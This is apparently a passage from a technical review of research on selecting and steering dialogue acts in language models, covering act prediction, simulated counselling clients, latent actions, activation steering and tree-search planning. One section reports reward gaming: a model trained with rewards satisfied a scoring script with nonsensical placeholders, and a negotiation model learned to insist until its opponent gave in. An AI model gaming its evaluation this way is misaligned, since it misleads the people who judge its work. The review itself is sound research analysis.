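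The signal names an act but doesn't specify how it relates to what both speakers already know, and some replies still fitted the conversation badly. Llama 3, told to inform the visitor about Royal Spice, said it had found "another Royal Spice", although the visitor had been asking about that restaurant all along. In another conversation, the operator simply confirmed that Parkside was the police station's address. Both models did the same without the signal, but with it they apologized for an earlier mistake or omission.

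Training can make models follow such labels more reliably. In *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026) trained open models on utterances with a bracketed label before and after each one. The trained models produced the requested kind of text more reliably than the same models without this training. The labels specified the difficulty or emotional tone of the language, but the same method could be used for dialogue acts. The test measured whether the text matched its label, which makes a conversation more human only if the labels follow a human order.

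### How much the two studies support the general claim

Rudolph and colleagues later cited both Shukuri and colleagues and Wagner and Ultes for the claim that language models don't reliably follow the order of human conversation or keep to a role.

The robot study gives almost no support for this. Shukuri and colleagues assume that language models can produce responses their designers didn't intend, and they build a system to prevent such responses without measuring how often they occur.

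Wagner and Ultes provide some evidence about order, since the models without a signal matched the operator's act in only a minority of replies. But those models lacked facts that the operator had, and the operator's act was only one of several acceptable ones. It is unclear whether a 35% match rate is low without knowing how often a second operator would have matched the first. Wagner (2024) concludes more narrowly from the same experiment that the controlled replies were "more likely to correspond to human-annotated references".

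Neither study tested whether models keep to their roles. The claim may still be true, and experiments that compare models directly with people support it better. But these two papers mainly show that designers can influence what a model does next.

### Predicting the next act

Rudolph and colleagues worked on predicting the next act, the half of the problem that Wagner and Ultes had left out. They trained models on German counselling conversations and planned to use the predictions later to control a simulated client. Their corpus has 76 role-played conversations and 60 kinds of act.

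The predictors were mostly *encoders*, language models that represent a text for classification instead of continuing it. An encoder read up to twelve recent utterances and gave each of the 60 acts a probability. One version also received the hand-made labels of earlier acts.

The usual way to train such a predictor is with *cross-entropy*, a penalty that grows as the probability of the recorded act falls. It treats all other acts as equally wrong, even those that would have suited the moment. Rudolph and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for departing from the corpus's transition matrix. If $p_j$ is the predicted probability of act $j$, $a^*$ is the recorded act, and $t_j$ is how often act $j$ follows the latest act in the training conversations, the loss is

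$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_{a^*} + \lambda \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{t_j}.$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the prediction from the table. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this divergence counts, and Rudolph and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1.5.

A transition that never occurs in the training conversations would have $t_j = 0$ and make the penalty infinite, so they added $10^{-8}$ to every entry. If the predictor gives such a transition a probability of 0.1, its term in the sum is

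$$0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-8}} = 0.1 \times 16.1 \approx 1.6$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That is expensive. A predictor that put all its probability on a single act that follows 40% of the time would have a total penalty of only $\ln(1/0.4) \approx 0.9$ nats. The penalty therefore discourages unseen transitions more than it discourages leaving out things that people often do.

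Some unseen transitions are probably acceptable, because each training set has only about 4,300 transitions, far too few to include every acceptable pair of acts. Rudolph and colleagues describe the added constant as a purely numerical safeguard, but it also determines how heavily the method penalizes these gaps. With a constant of $10^{-4}$, the same term would be 0.7 nats instead of 1.6.

### What the penalty improved

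The main score is *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores of all 60 acts, so a rare act counts as much as a common one. The table also shows how often the recorded act was among a predictor's top three guesses, and a score called Cum70.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 | Recorded act in top three | Cum70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder (GBERT-large), with penalty | 0.102 | 34% | 0.894 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompt only | 0.091 | 25% | 0.550 |
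| Transition matrix alone | 0.056 | 32% | 1.00 |
| Simple recurrent network, with penalty | 0.003 | 21% | 0.751 |

All the macro-F1 scores are low, partly because several acts are often acceptable and only one counts as correct. No people tried the task, so nobody knows how close 0.102 is to the best possible score.

GPT-5-mini had descriptions of the 60 acts but no labelled examples, yet it came within 0.011 of the best encoder on macro-F1. That gap is no larger than the variation between test sets. When three guesses were allowed, the encoder and the table alone both did clearly better than GPT-5-mini. Some of that advantage may come from knowing how the annotators used their labels, which GPT-5-mini had no chance to learn.

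For each of seven encoders, Rudolph and colleagues compared the best results with and without the penalty, which averaged 0.092 and 0.083 respectively. This comparison favours the penalty, because trying four positive weights but only one weight of zero gave it more chances of a lucky result. Their paired tests are more convincing, and the effect they show is probably real but small. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty improved macro-F1 in 37 of 44 comparisons, 25 of them statistically significant, by an average of 0.007.

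They repeated the experiment on HOPE, a corpus of English counselling conversations with 15 kinds of act. With a penalty weight of 0.5, macro-F1 rose from 0.309 to 0.319, again less than the variation between test sets. The share of recorded acts among the model's top three predictions fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1%. The predictions also moved closer to the transition matrix, which the penalty trains the model to match.

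### Why a higher Cum70 is not more human

Cum70 is the share of predictions that are common transitions. For each act, the common transitions are the most frequent ones in the training conversations, added in order of frequency until they cover 70% of all transitions from that act.

Suppose that after a question, people answer 60% of the time, ask a question back 25% of the time, and just acknowledge it 15% of the time. The list then contains answers and return questions. People would score 0.85 because acknowledgments are not on the list, while a program that always predicted an answer would score 1.00.

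The transition matrix alone scores 1.00 because it always predicts the most frequent next act, which is always on the list. People would score at least 0.70 on the conversations used to build the table, but their score on new conversations isn't published. The best encoder, at 0.894, may therefore be more regular than human conversation, while GPT-5-mini, at 0.550, is probably less regular. The recurrent network, at 0.751, is perhaps closer to people than either, although it was very poor at prediction.

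The same problem appeared when Rudolph and colleagues tried their method on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls. As they increased the weight from 0 to 1.5, Cum70 rose from 0.901 to 0.986, but macro-F1 fell from 0.169 to 0.144. For 69% of acts in that corpus, the most common next act is a statement other than an opinion. The penalty pushed the predictor towards this act and away from rarer ones.

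To imitate people, a controller should sample dialogue acts according to their predicted probabilities instead of always picking the most likely one. Rudolph and colleagues tested neither approach in a conversation, because they didn't connect their predictor to a model that writes replies. A live system would also have to label the earlier utterances itself, and its mistakes would affect the next prediction.

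### Drawing a client's acts from human frequencies

Other researchers had already tested selection and realization together. In *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) simulated clients with problems such as smoking or drinking. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change.

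Their software first decides whether the client is still denying the problem, is considering change, or is ready to plan for it. It then combines two sets of probabilities for the next act. GPT-3.5 estimates one set from the conversation, and the other records how often human clients in the same state, and with the same openness to advice, performed each act:

$$\pi(a \mid c) = \tfrac12\, p_{\text{model}}(a \mid c) + \tfrac12\, p_{\text{human}}(a \mid \text{state}, \text{openness}).$$

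The software draws an act from the mixture and instructs GPT-3.5 to perform it. For acts such as informing or hesitating, it also selects which part of the client's background to mention. The model therefore doesn't have to track how often it performs each act. This matters because models told to match human frequencies can badly overproduce some behaviours, as Kamoi and colleagues found.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with simpler prompts in simulated sessions with a counsellor that also ran on GPT-3.5. The divergence in the table is the KL divergence between the frequencies of simulated and human clients' acts. Four psychology experts, all co-authors of the study, rated the realism of sessions for six clients on a scale of 1 to 5.

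| Client | Divergence of acts | Turns until motivated | Motivated by turn 20 | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told only the problem | 0.39 | 6.6 | 100% | – |
| Told the full profile | 0.15 | 9.8 | 96% | 2.38 |
| Told the profile and the possible acts | 0.13 | 9.9 | 94% | 2.50 |
| Told which act to perform | 0.06 | 18.6 | 69% | 3.16 |
| Human | 0 | 27.6 | 48% | 4.72 |

Describing the possible acts in the prompt and letting GPT-3.5 choose made little difference. Selecting the act outside the model worked considerably better. The simulated clients then took about twice as long to become motivated, which was closer to the human pace but still too fast.

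The frequencies improved partly because half of the mixture consisted of human frequencies, which Yang and colleagues took from the same 86 sessions they compared the results with. New sessions would provide a stricter test. The divergence also counts single acts, so it ignores their order.

The slower change of heart is better evidence about order, but the selected acts may not have caused it, because the software let a client start considering change only after the counsellor had mentioned that client's particular motive. Testing a client with this rule but no selected acts would show how much each contributes. The human sessions were also transcripts of demonstration videos, which may be tidier than private counselling.

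### From a planned order to a spoken one

Qi and Inaba (2026, *CounselTraj*) trained a predictor on human conversations and connected it to a much newer language model to expand short, model-written counselling dialogues into full sessions. One model wrote both speakers' lines.

The first comparison used existing collections. Human clients, whether real or role-played, gave backchannels in 9% to 12% of their utterances and asked for advice in about 1%. In three Chinese collections written by models, clients gave almost no backchannels and asked for advice in 5% to 13% of their utterances. Human clients also resisted the counsellor's suggestions in 1% to 2% of their utterances, compared with less than 0.2% for the simulated clients.

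To teach a model a more human pattern, Qi and Inaba used 1,006 Japanese sessions in which trained counsellors played both roles. A language model labelled every utterance and rewrote each session as a short Chinese dialogue. They then trained Qwen3-8B to read a short dialogue and produce the sequence of dialogue acts for a full session.

Each time the planner chooses an act, the software adds several adjustments to the model's own score. One comes from a transition matrix like that of Rudolph and colleagues, with a weight of 0.12 compared with 4.0 for the model. Others discourage repetition, rule out advice that comes too early, and favour acts suited to the topic and the stage of the session. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then writes the dialogue from the plan, but can depart from it where the conversation would otherwise sound unnatural.

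Each act occurred about as often in the plans as in the human sessions, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.026, but this measure again ignores order and doesn't cover the finished dialogues. To measure how closely the dialogues followed their plans, Qi and Inaba labelled the acts in each dialogue and found the longest series that appeared in the same order in both. For example, if the plan is ask, answer, acknowledge, suggest, thank, and the dialogue is ask, answer, suggest, agree, thank, four of the dialogue's five acts match. On average, 57.7% of the acts in a dialogue matched its plan.

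Even two unrelated sequences share many acts in the same order. Two random sequences of about ninety acts, drawn from ten equally common kinds, would score a little over 40%. Unrelated counselling plans could score higher, since they all begin with greetings and end with thanks. Labelling mistakes, however, make the dialogues appear to follow their plans less closely than they do. Scoring each dialogue against a plan made for a different one would show how much of the 57.7% comes from following the plan.

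### Does the plan have to fit?

Qi and Inaba did try mismatched plans when they measured quality. Two language models scored 600 dialogues in each version from 0 to 5 on the completeness of the session, the quality of the counselling and the client's engagement. The averages were:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original short dialogue | 2.36 |
| Expanded without a plan | 2.43 |
| Expanded with another dialogue's plan | 3.41 |
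| Expanded with a plan by a prompted model | 3.61 |
| The same, with three human examples | 3.87 |
| Expanded with the trained planner's plan | 4.24 |

More than half of the gain over expansion without a plan came from having any plan, even one made for a different client. A plan prescribes a long session and a variety of acts, and the judges probably rewarded both. The rest of the gain came from using a plan suited to the conversation. A model shown only three human sequences came fairly close to the specially trained planner.

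These scores measure how good a session seemed to the judges, not how closely it followed the order of human conversation. Qi and Inaba also had three psychology students compare some of the expanded dialogues with dialogues from professional counselling books. The students preferred the book dialogues in 46% of their judgements and the expanded ones in 28%, with the rest tied. Book dialogues are presumably chosen as good examples, so this comparison doesn't show how closely the expanded dialogues resemble ordinary counselling either.

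### When the other speaker has a say

A complete plan works in this setting because one model writes both sides, so nobody can depart from the sequence. A trainee talking to a simulated client may do something unexpected. If the client's next planned act is to give thanks, but the trainee has just asked about the sister, following the plan would leave the question unanswered.

*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) makes a similar objection to PsyCLIENT, a simulator in which the client follows a fixed sequence. It argues that such sequences restrict the strategies a counsellor can try. A trainee may learn little about the effect of a good or bad question because the client's next act is already decided.

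Selecting one act at a time avoids this. DynPatient, a simulated client described in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), first checks whether the counsellor has touched on something that matters to the client. It then updates the client's readiness to change, selects an act and writes the reply. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) models the client's emotional reaction and behaviour before each reply. It also holds back the client's formative memories until the counsellor has built enough trust, although the client may mention symptoms early on.

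*PsyProbe* (2026) applies the same idea to the counsellor's side. Its system predicts which acts should come next, then writes a short plan for each one, with a therapeutic goal, points to cover and hints about tone. For an open question, the plan might be to find out how a problem affects the client's daily life. The name of an act alone doesn't specify any of this, which may help explain why a model can perform the requested act and still say something that doesn't fit.

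Choosing the dialogue act in a separate step helps only if it leads to better choices than the model would make without it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* that language models choose supportive strategies with low accuracy and strongly favour some of them. If the same model names an act before performing it, this bias becomes visible but can still affect the conversation.

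## Can the next act be learned or steered inside the model?

The controllers in the previous section choose from a list of acts that somebody wrote, and most of them learn from conversations labelled with that list, which are expensive to produce. *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision* (Hudeček and Dušek, 2022) describes a call centre that has plenty of transcripts but nobody to label them, and where even designing a suitable list of acts could cost a lot. Different corpora also use incompatible lists, so a model trained on one can't simply learn more from another. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) objects that ready-made strategies for tasks such as emotional support are coarse and ignore context, and that a list of them may be incomplete.

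An alternative is a *latent dialogue act*, an internal variable or direction in a model that represents a dialogue act. A model can learn such variables from conversations, or researchers can look for them in an existing model.

### The act as a hidden variable

Write $c$ for the conversation so far, $x$ for the next response and $z$ for the latent act. The probability of the response is then

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid z, c).$$

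The first factor selects an act, and the second puts it into words. The formula has the same form as Kang and colleagues' mixture of speakers, with acts in place of speakers.

Suppose a client has just said that their sister has stopped speaking to them, and the model has only two latent acts, asking and advising. It gives asking a probability of 0.7 and advising 0.3. The reply "Did the two of you quarrel?" has a probability of 0.02 if the model is asking and 0.001 if it is advising. Its overall probability is

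$$0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.0143.$$

Anyone who sees the reply can also work backwards. Asking contributes 0.014 of the 0.0143, so the chance that the model was asking is about 98%. This backward step makes it possible to learn without labels. During training, a second network $q$ sees the real reply and estimates which latent act produced it. The whole system then maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the reply:

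$$\log p(x \mid c) \ge \sum_z q(z \mid x, c) \log p(x \mid z, c) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, c)\,\|\,p(z \mid c)\big).$$

The first term rewards latent acts from which the model can reconstruct the reply. The second penalizes latent acts that the model couldn't have predicted from the conversation. After training, a designer can set $z$ directly. In the example, setting $z$ to "asking" raises the reply's probability to 0.02.

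However, these formulas don't require the two values of $z$ to mean "asking" and "advising". The model could use them to separate short replies from long ones if that predicted the text equally well. It could also ignore $z$. If $p(x \mid z, c)$ is the same for both values, the model may still write good replies, but setting $z$ will not affect them.

### Rewarding acts instead of words

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, applied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, to latent actions instead of words. The usual method treated every word as a separate action, which was a problem because the model had thousands of options at each step and the reward might come hundreds of words later. Zhao and colleagues had the model choose one latent action per turn and used the rewards to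 adjust only this choice. They trained the part that turned the action into words on human dialogues, then left it unchanged.

Their latent actions were much more detailed than ordinary dialogue acts such as "ask". Each action consisted of ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about ten trillion combinations. The model generated the reply's words from the latent action alone, using $p(x \mid z)$ instead of $p(x \mid z, c)$. The action was therefore closer to a compressed sketch of the reply than to a label, because it had to carry everything the reply needed from the conversation.

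They tested the method on MultiWOZ. Success is the share of dialogues in which the information service gives the visitor everything they requested. BLEU again measures overlap with the human operator's wording.

| What the rewards adjust | Success: before | Success: after | BLEU: before | BLEU: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 61.0% | 79.1% | 18.9 | 1.4 |
| Latent actions | 57.4% | 79.2% | 19.1 | 12.8 |

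Human operators had a success score of 82.3%. The word-level model came close by repeating placeholders for train numbers and days, which satisfied the scoring script but made no sense as language. In a negotiation game, a word-level model learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball because its simulated opponent would then give in. The number of different responses it used fell from 109 to 5, while the latent-action model's rose from 58 to 202.

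Latent actions clearly kept the language from degrading, but they didn't make the model's choices more human. The part of the model that wrote the words didn't change, so the fall in BLEU from 19.1 to 12.8 must come from choosing different latent actions. The model learned which actions earned rewards, and these took it further from what the operators had said. BLEU compares only wording, so it doesn't measure how far the order of acts changed.

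### Latent acts that keep their names

Wu, Gung and colleagues (2023) object in *DiactTOD* that latent actions learned without labels are hard to interpret and control. Their system keeps the labels but uses sentence-BERT to turn each one into a vector. Sentence-BERT gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so differently worded labels from different corpora can end up close together. A policy network then learns to predict the next act's vector from the conversation and the database results.

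When the system runs, it compares its predicted vector $\hat z$ with a table $S$ of permitted acts and selects the nearest:

$$z' = \arg\min_{z \in S} \lVert z - \hat z \rVert.$$

Designers control the system by removing rows from the table. For example, if they delete every act that doesn't provide a phone number, the system has to select one that does.

This method isn't trained to reproduce the variety in what people do. Training minimizes the squared distance to the recorded act's vector, so the best prediction is the average of the vectors for the acts people perform in that situation. If people ask 70% of the time and advise 30%, the average lies closer to asking, and the system will ask every time. With three or more acts, the average could even lie closest to one that people rarely choose.

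Wu and colleagues trained the system on about a million utterances, two thirds of them from corpora with act labels. Without any training on MultiWOZ, it reached a success rate of 71.4%, compared with 62.1% for the best competing model, which had trained on 50 MultiWOZ dialogues. After training on the full corpus, it reached 84.2% when it had to work out the database query itself and 90.2% when it did not. Its combined scores for success and wording were the best at the time.

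Removing rows from the table raised success from 55.4% to 71.4% in the version without MultiWOZ training, but lowered BLEU from 6.6 to 4.2. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the rules for removing rows with the benchmark's measures in mind, so the gain in success may not carry over to other goals. In a separate test on the fully trained system, supplying the human operator's actual acts raised BLEU from 17.5 to 29.6. These acts also supply some content, including topics such as price, but the size of the gain suggests that selecting the act was a major weakness.

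### Latent actions in larger models

He and colleagues applied the idea to the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 without changing the model's weights. Their system, LDPP, learns a set of vectors from unlabelled dialogues and can blend several of them for one reply. A small adapter converts the blend into input for the model. The system first learns to predict which vectors fit the better human replies, then uses reinforcement learning on recorded dialogues, with ratings from ChatGPT.

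On a test of emotional support, LDPP succeeded in 90.3% of conversations, compared with 61.3% for Qwen alone and 81.0% for ChatGPT. Without reinforcement learning, when it only learned the latent acts in human replies and imitated them, it succeeded in 62.3%, barely more than Qwen alone, and on two other tests it scored lower than Qwen alone. The full system also finished in 4.1 turns on average, compared with 7.6 for Qwen alone. The researchers count shorter conversations as better, which is reasonable for a tool, but length is a poor measure of how closely the conversations resemble human ones.

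*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 latent actions in models that handle images and text. Rewarding these actions worked about 4% better on average than rewarding words, and produced more varied replies during training. But the model selects a new action for every token (a word or part of a word), so a typical reply contains about 200. These actions are far smaller units than dialogue acts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what they mean.

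### Reading the next move from a model's activations

In *LATENT-IM*, Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026) looked for dialogue acts inside existing models that accept both speech and text. They left the models' weights unchanged and, as in older dialogue systems, separated choosing an act from putting it into words.

The main corpus is MapTask, in which one person describes a route and another draws it on a slightly different map. In FindTask, a helper looks for objects in a kitchen, and in CReST, a searcher follows directions through a building. The models always played the follower, who can make five moves: acknowledge an instruction, check an interpretation of it, query something missing, explain what they see, or reply to a question.

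To select a move, the software averages the model's activations over each turn at one layer. A small network with half a million parameters takes these averages in order and predicts the follower's next move. The table shows how often each method's prediction matched the human move.

| Selector | MapTask | FindTask | CReST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common move | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
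| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Transition matrix, given the true last move | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Same network, reading only the words | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Network reading activations | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The activations evidently contain useful information about the next move, but not much more than the words themselves. The largest advantage is on FindTask, which has only 156 test turns. On MapTask, which has 2,705, a simple transition matrix did better, though it was given a human label for the previous move. The poor result for GPT-4o suggests that reading activations works better than asking a model, but the activations came from other models.

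### Producing a chosen move

For realization, Avsian and colleagues used activation steering, the technique used in the experiments with the user role vector. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that steering can control things as different as refusal and personality, although exactly why it works is unclear.

The role vector was a simple difference between two sets of activations, and Avsian and colleagues changed this recipe in two ways. For each human reply in the MapTask training data, they measured how the activations changed between the last token of the conversation and the first token of the reply. They then looked for the direction that best separated one move from the rest. If $\nu_m$ and $\nu_{\neg m}$ are the average changes for move $m$ and for all other moves, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the changes vary within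 each group, the direction is

$$w_m \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\nu_m - \nu_{\neg m}).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to features that vary a lot among replies of the same kind. The software converts the result back into the model's activation space and adds it, at a fixed strength, to every token the model writes.

When the researchers supplied the correct move, the three steered models produced it in 60.0% of cases on average, compared with 34.4% without steering or any other control. The strongest alternative reached 49.6% by naming the move in the prompt, showing ten examples, and using a classifier to choose among ten generated replies.

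The directions came only from MapTask but worked on the other corpora too. The gain over the uncontrolled models was 24 percentage points on MapTask, 25 on FindTask and 27 on CReST. This is good evidence that the directions aren't specific to maps. But in all three tasks one person instructs another, so the results don't show whether the directions would work in counselling or casual talk.

A further test applied each direction to the same MapTask contexts, regardless of what the human had done there. The query direction raised the share of queries from 5% to 96%, and the explanation direction raised the share of explanations from 7% to 70%. The reply direction hardly worked, producing a reply only 14% of the time, so the full system doesn't steer when it selects that move.

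Avsian and colleagues also found a direction for ending a turn. Responses averaged 25 words without steering, 10 at one extreme of steering along this direction and 71 at the other. Human followers' acknowledgements, queries and replies are typically two or three words long, so the models were wordy even at the 10-word extreme.

### What a 0.60 selector implies

Suppose the selector picks the human's move 60% of the time, steering produces the selected move 60% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Both steps then succeed in 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of turns. When both steps fail, the model makes one of the four moves that weren't selected, and one of those is the human's. If the four are equally likely, this adds 0.40 × 0.40 × ¼ = 4%, for a total of 40%. Perfect steering would raise the total only to 60%, the selector's accuracy.

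The complete system scored 46.9%, somewhat better than this estimate, partly because it shortens some turns and doesn't steer replies. Avsian and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on human replies. Fine-tuning scored 46.6%, and they describe the two methods as comparable. The results by corpus are less even. The figures for the first three methods are averages over the three models.

| Method | MapTask | FindTask | CReST |
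|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 33.5% | 27.6% | 42.1% |
| Latent-IM | 39.4% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 45.9% | 38.5% | 55.5% |
| Always the most common move | 47% | 41% | 37% |

Latent-IM and fine-tuning tie overall only because of FindTask, the smallest test set, where one of the fine-tuned models scored 25%. If every turn counts equally, Latent-IM scores about 41% and fine-tuning about 47%. The fine-tuned models also learned from at most 1,000 text examples, although MapTask alone has 8,876 training turns. Their wording was much closer to the human replies, with an average BLEU of 25 against 14 for Latent-IM. Steering is therefore attractive more for its convenience than its accuracy, since it leaves the model unchanged and lets a designer choose a different move.

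We can learn little from a match rate, as the last row of the table shows. Acknowledgement is the most common move on MapTask, so a follower that only ever said "okay" would match people about 47% of the time, more often than either method, if the classifier labelled every reply correctly.

People also respond differently in nearly identical situations. After the question "do you see what I mean", one follower in the corpus said "yeah" and another asked whether to go straight up. Avsian and colleagues estimated a ceiling for the selector's score from how often people make the most common move after each type of instruction or question. The selector scored 0.61 against a ceiling of 0.68 where people mostly agree, and 0.46 against a ceiling of 0.49 where they vary more. Avsian and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors reflect followers' free choices.

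That conclusion goes too far, because the ceiling is based only on the type of the previous turn. A selector that used more information about the situation could exceed it. Giving the selector the follower's map made no difference, which is surprising because a missing landmark is an obvious reason to ask a question. The selector may have been unable to use the map.

To reproduce human order, the selector would also have to sample moves at their predicted rates instead of always choosing the most likely one, although this would lower its match rate. Sampling would probably work with Latent-IM's selector, because its uncertainty had a 0.95 correlation with the variety in people's choices.

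### Does a latent act mean what its label says?

A classifier may find an act in a model's activations because it has learned to recognize words typical of that act. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) shows how to test for this. In its 120 messages, people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. The recognition and criticism versions end with the same words, and only an earlier clause shows which the person wants.

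A simple classifier trained on the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the person's intention every time, even for phrasings it hadn't been trained on. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. But the Qwen model didn't always act on the information in its activations. When people wanted recognition, it avoided giving unsolicited feedback only 65% of the time, and steering raised this to 98%.

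Kwon's study concerns what the user wants, not which act the model will perform, and only three of the six models tested showed a clear gap. It still distinguishes finding an intention in a model's activations from showing that the model uses it. Steering that changes the behaviour also doesn't prove that the direction means exactly what its label suggests. At the strength that worked best, for example, Kwon's steering could make the model withhold feedback even when the user had explicitly asked for it.

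Latent-IM's directions change behaviour in the intended way for four of the five moves. But they come from activations at the first token of human replies, and different moves tend to begin with different words. The direction for acknowledging may therefore partly represent the word "okay", and the direction for querying may partly represent "what" or "do".

The direction for replies failed, which supports this suspicion. Avsian and colleagues attribute the failure to overlap with acknowledgement. "Yeah" is a reply after a question and an acknowledgement after an instruction, so the previous turn determines which it is. A direction that mostly captures how a reply begins would not separate the two. Adjacency pairs depend on this kind of relation between turns, so the failure is more serious than one weak direction out of five would suggest.

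Hudeček and Dušek interpret unnamed latent acts with a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to the latent values to predict the system's action, such as offering a restaurant. The tree shows designers which values go with which actions. But it can combine several values, so accurate predictions don't prove that any single value represents an act.

It is also hard to tell which move a steered reply performs. Avsian and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to label the moves. Its labels matched the corpus labels on 78.5% of human replies and the choice of a majority of human annotators on 73.9% of generated ones. They also used it to choose where and how strongly to steer, which could have inflated the scores. The bias is probably limited, because the annotators' labels ranked seven methods in almost the same order as Qwen's. However, the annotators only named the move, so a question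 about something the instructor had just explained would still count as a successful query.

### From single moves to whole conversations

Nobody has yet shown that this kind of control produces human-like sequences. Avsian and colleagues gave the model a human conversation before each turn it generated and scored only that reply. Zhao and colleagues' rewards on MultiWOZ also came from recorded conversations, which stayed the same regardless of the model's replies.

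In a live conversation, Latent-IM's selector would have to read the model's own earlier turns, which are longer than the human turns it learned from. One wrong move could also change everything after it, because an instructor who received a query instead of an "okay" would say something different next. To test the control directly, researchers could have the steered model complete whole map tasks with people, and then compare the transitions between moves with those in human pairs. The accuracy of the finished routes would show whether the control also helped with the task.

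The two results could differ, because people don't always make the most useful move. In one MapTask conversation, the instructor tells the follower to walk north to the Roman baths, and the follower says "Uh-huh." The follower waits until after the next instruction to mention that their map has no Roman baths. A model that asked about the baths immediately would be less like this follower but more helpful to the instructor.

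## Does planning several turns ahead give better control?

The dialogue act that looks best now can make the rest of the conversation worse. For example, when a client asks whether to write to their sister, a counsellor's answer of "Yes, write tonight" seems helpful, but the letter may make matters worse if the two are in court over a house and the counsellor hasn't found that out. Rudolph and colleagues note that in counselling, exploration normally comes before intervention. A controller that judges each act only by its immediate effect doesn't account for the later benefit of exploring first.

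A planner treats the conversation as a series of states, acts and outcomes. The state $s$ is everything said so far. The speaker performs an act $a$, the other person replies, and the two together produce a new state $s'$. When the conversation ends, its outcome has a value, such as 1 if the client leaves with a workable plan and 0 otherwise. Before the end, the value of an act is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

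The value of an act is therefore the value of the best continuation it allows, averaged over the replies it might get. This value is hard to calculate because nobody knows the probabilities $P$, and a person can reply in practically unlimited ways.

Kenneth Li argues in The Gradient's *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* (2024) that the original form of preference training treats each reply as a separate decision, so a model learns little about how its replies affect the rest of the conversation.

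### Rehearsing a conversation before speaking

Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, had a language model simulate possible continuations of a conversation before each reply. Their system, GDP-Zero, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in programs that play Go. It samples many continuations and takes more samples from the promising ones. GDP-Zero needs no training, because ChatGPT proposes the dialogue acts, simulates both speakers and estimates how well the conversation is going.

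The task was to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children, using seven acts such as greeting, appealing to emotion and proposing a donation. Each search has four steps:

1. Starting from the real conversation, the software follows the highest-scoring act at each point until it reaches one it hasn't explored. Along the way, ChatGPT writes the persuader's lines and the listener's replies.
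2. At the new point, ChatGPT proposes the next act 15 times, and the software turns its answers into probabilities.
3. To estimate the value, the software adds the question "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?" and has ChatGPT answer ten times as the listener. Answers count from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation, and their average is the value.
4. The software adds this value to the running average of every act on the path.

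The score in the first step is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is now the running average, $N$ counts how often the search has tried an act, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours acts that have gone well, and the second favours acts the search has neglected. The usual version of this rule also multiplies the second term by the proposal probabilities, which the published formula leaves out.

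Suppose a counsellor can only ask or advise. The values below are invented, and $c$ is 1. Ties go to advising at the first step and to the other act after that.

| Search | Acts rehearsed | Value | Advise first: tries, average | Ask first: tries, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | advise | 0.4 | 1, 0.40 | 0, – |
| 2 | ask | 0.2 | 1, 0.40 | 1, 0.20 |
| 3 | advise, ask | −0.2 | 2, 0.10 | 1, 0.20 |
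| 4 | ask, advise | 0.8 | 2, 0.10 | 2, 0.50 |
| 5 | ask, advise, ask | 0.6 | 2, 0.10 | 3, 0.53 |

After two searches, advising looks better. The third search follows advising one turn further, and the client withdraws. Asking then scores $0.2 + \sqrt{3}/2 = 1.07$ and advising $0.1 + \sqrt{3}/3 = 0.68$, so the fourth search tries asking and shows that advice works well after a question. The software chooses the act it has tried most often, which is now asking.

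GDP-Zero's tree stores only the acts, and the sentences can change from one search to the next. If the tree kept a single simulated reply at each point, one odd reply would distort everything planned after it. For each act, the system keeps up to three versions of the simulated conversation, then outputs the line that led to the best estimated outcome.

### What the rehearsals gained

Yu and colleagues first compared replies at 154 points in recorded conversations, using ChatGPT to judge which reply was more persuasive. With 10 searches per reply, which took 36 seconds, the judge preferred GDP-Zero's replies to plain ChatGPT's 51% of the time. With 50 searches, the figure rose to 59%, but planning took more than 12 minutes. Encouraging the search to explore more raised the 10-search figure to 58% without extra computation.

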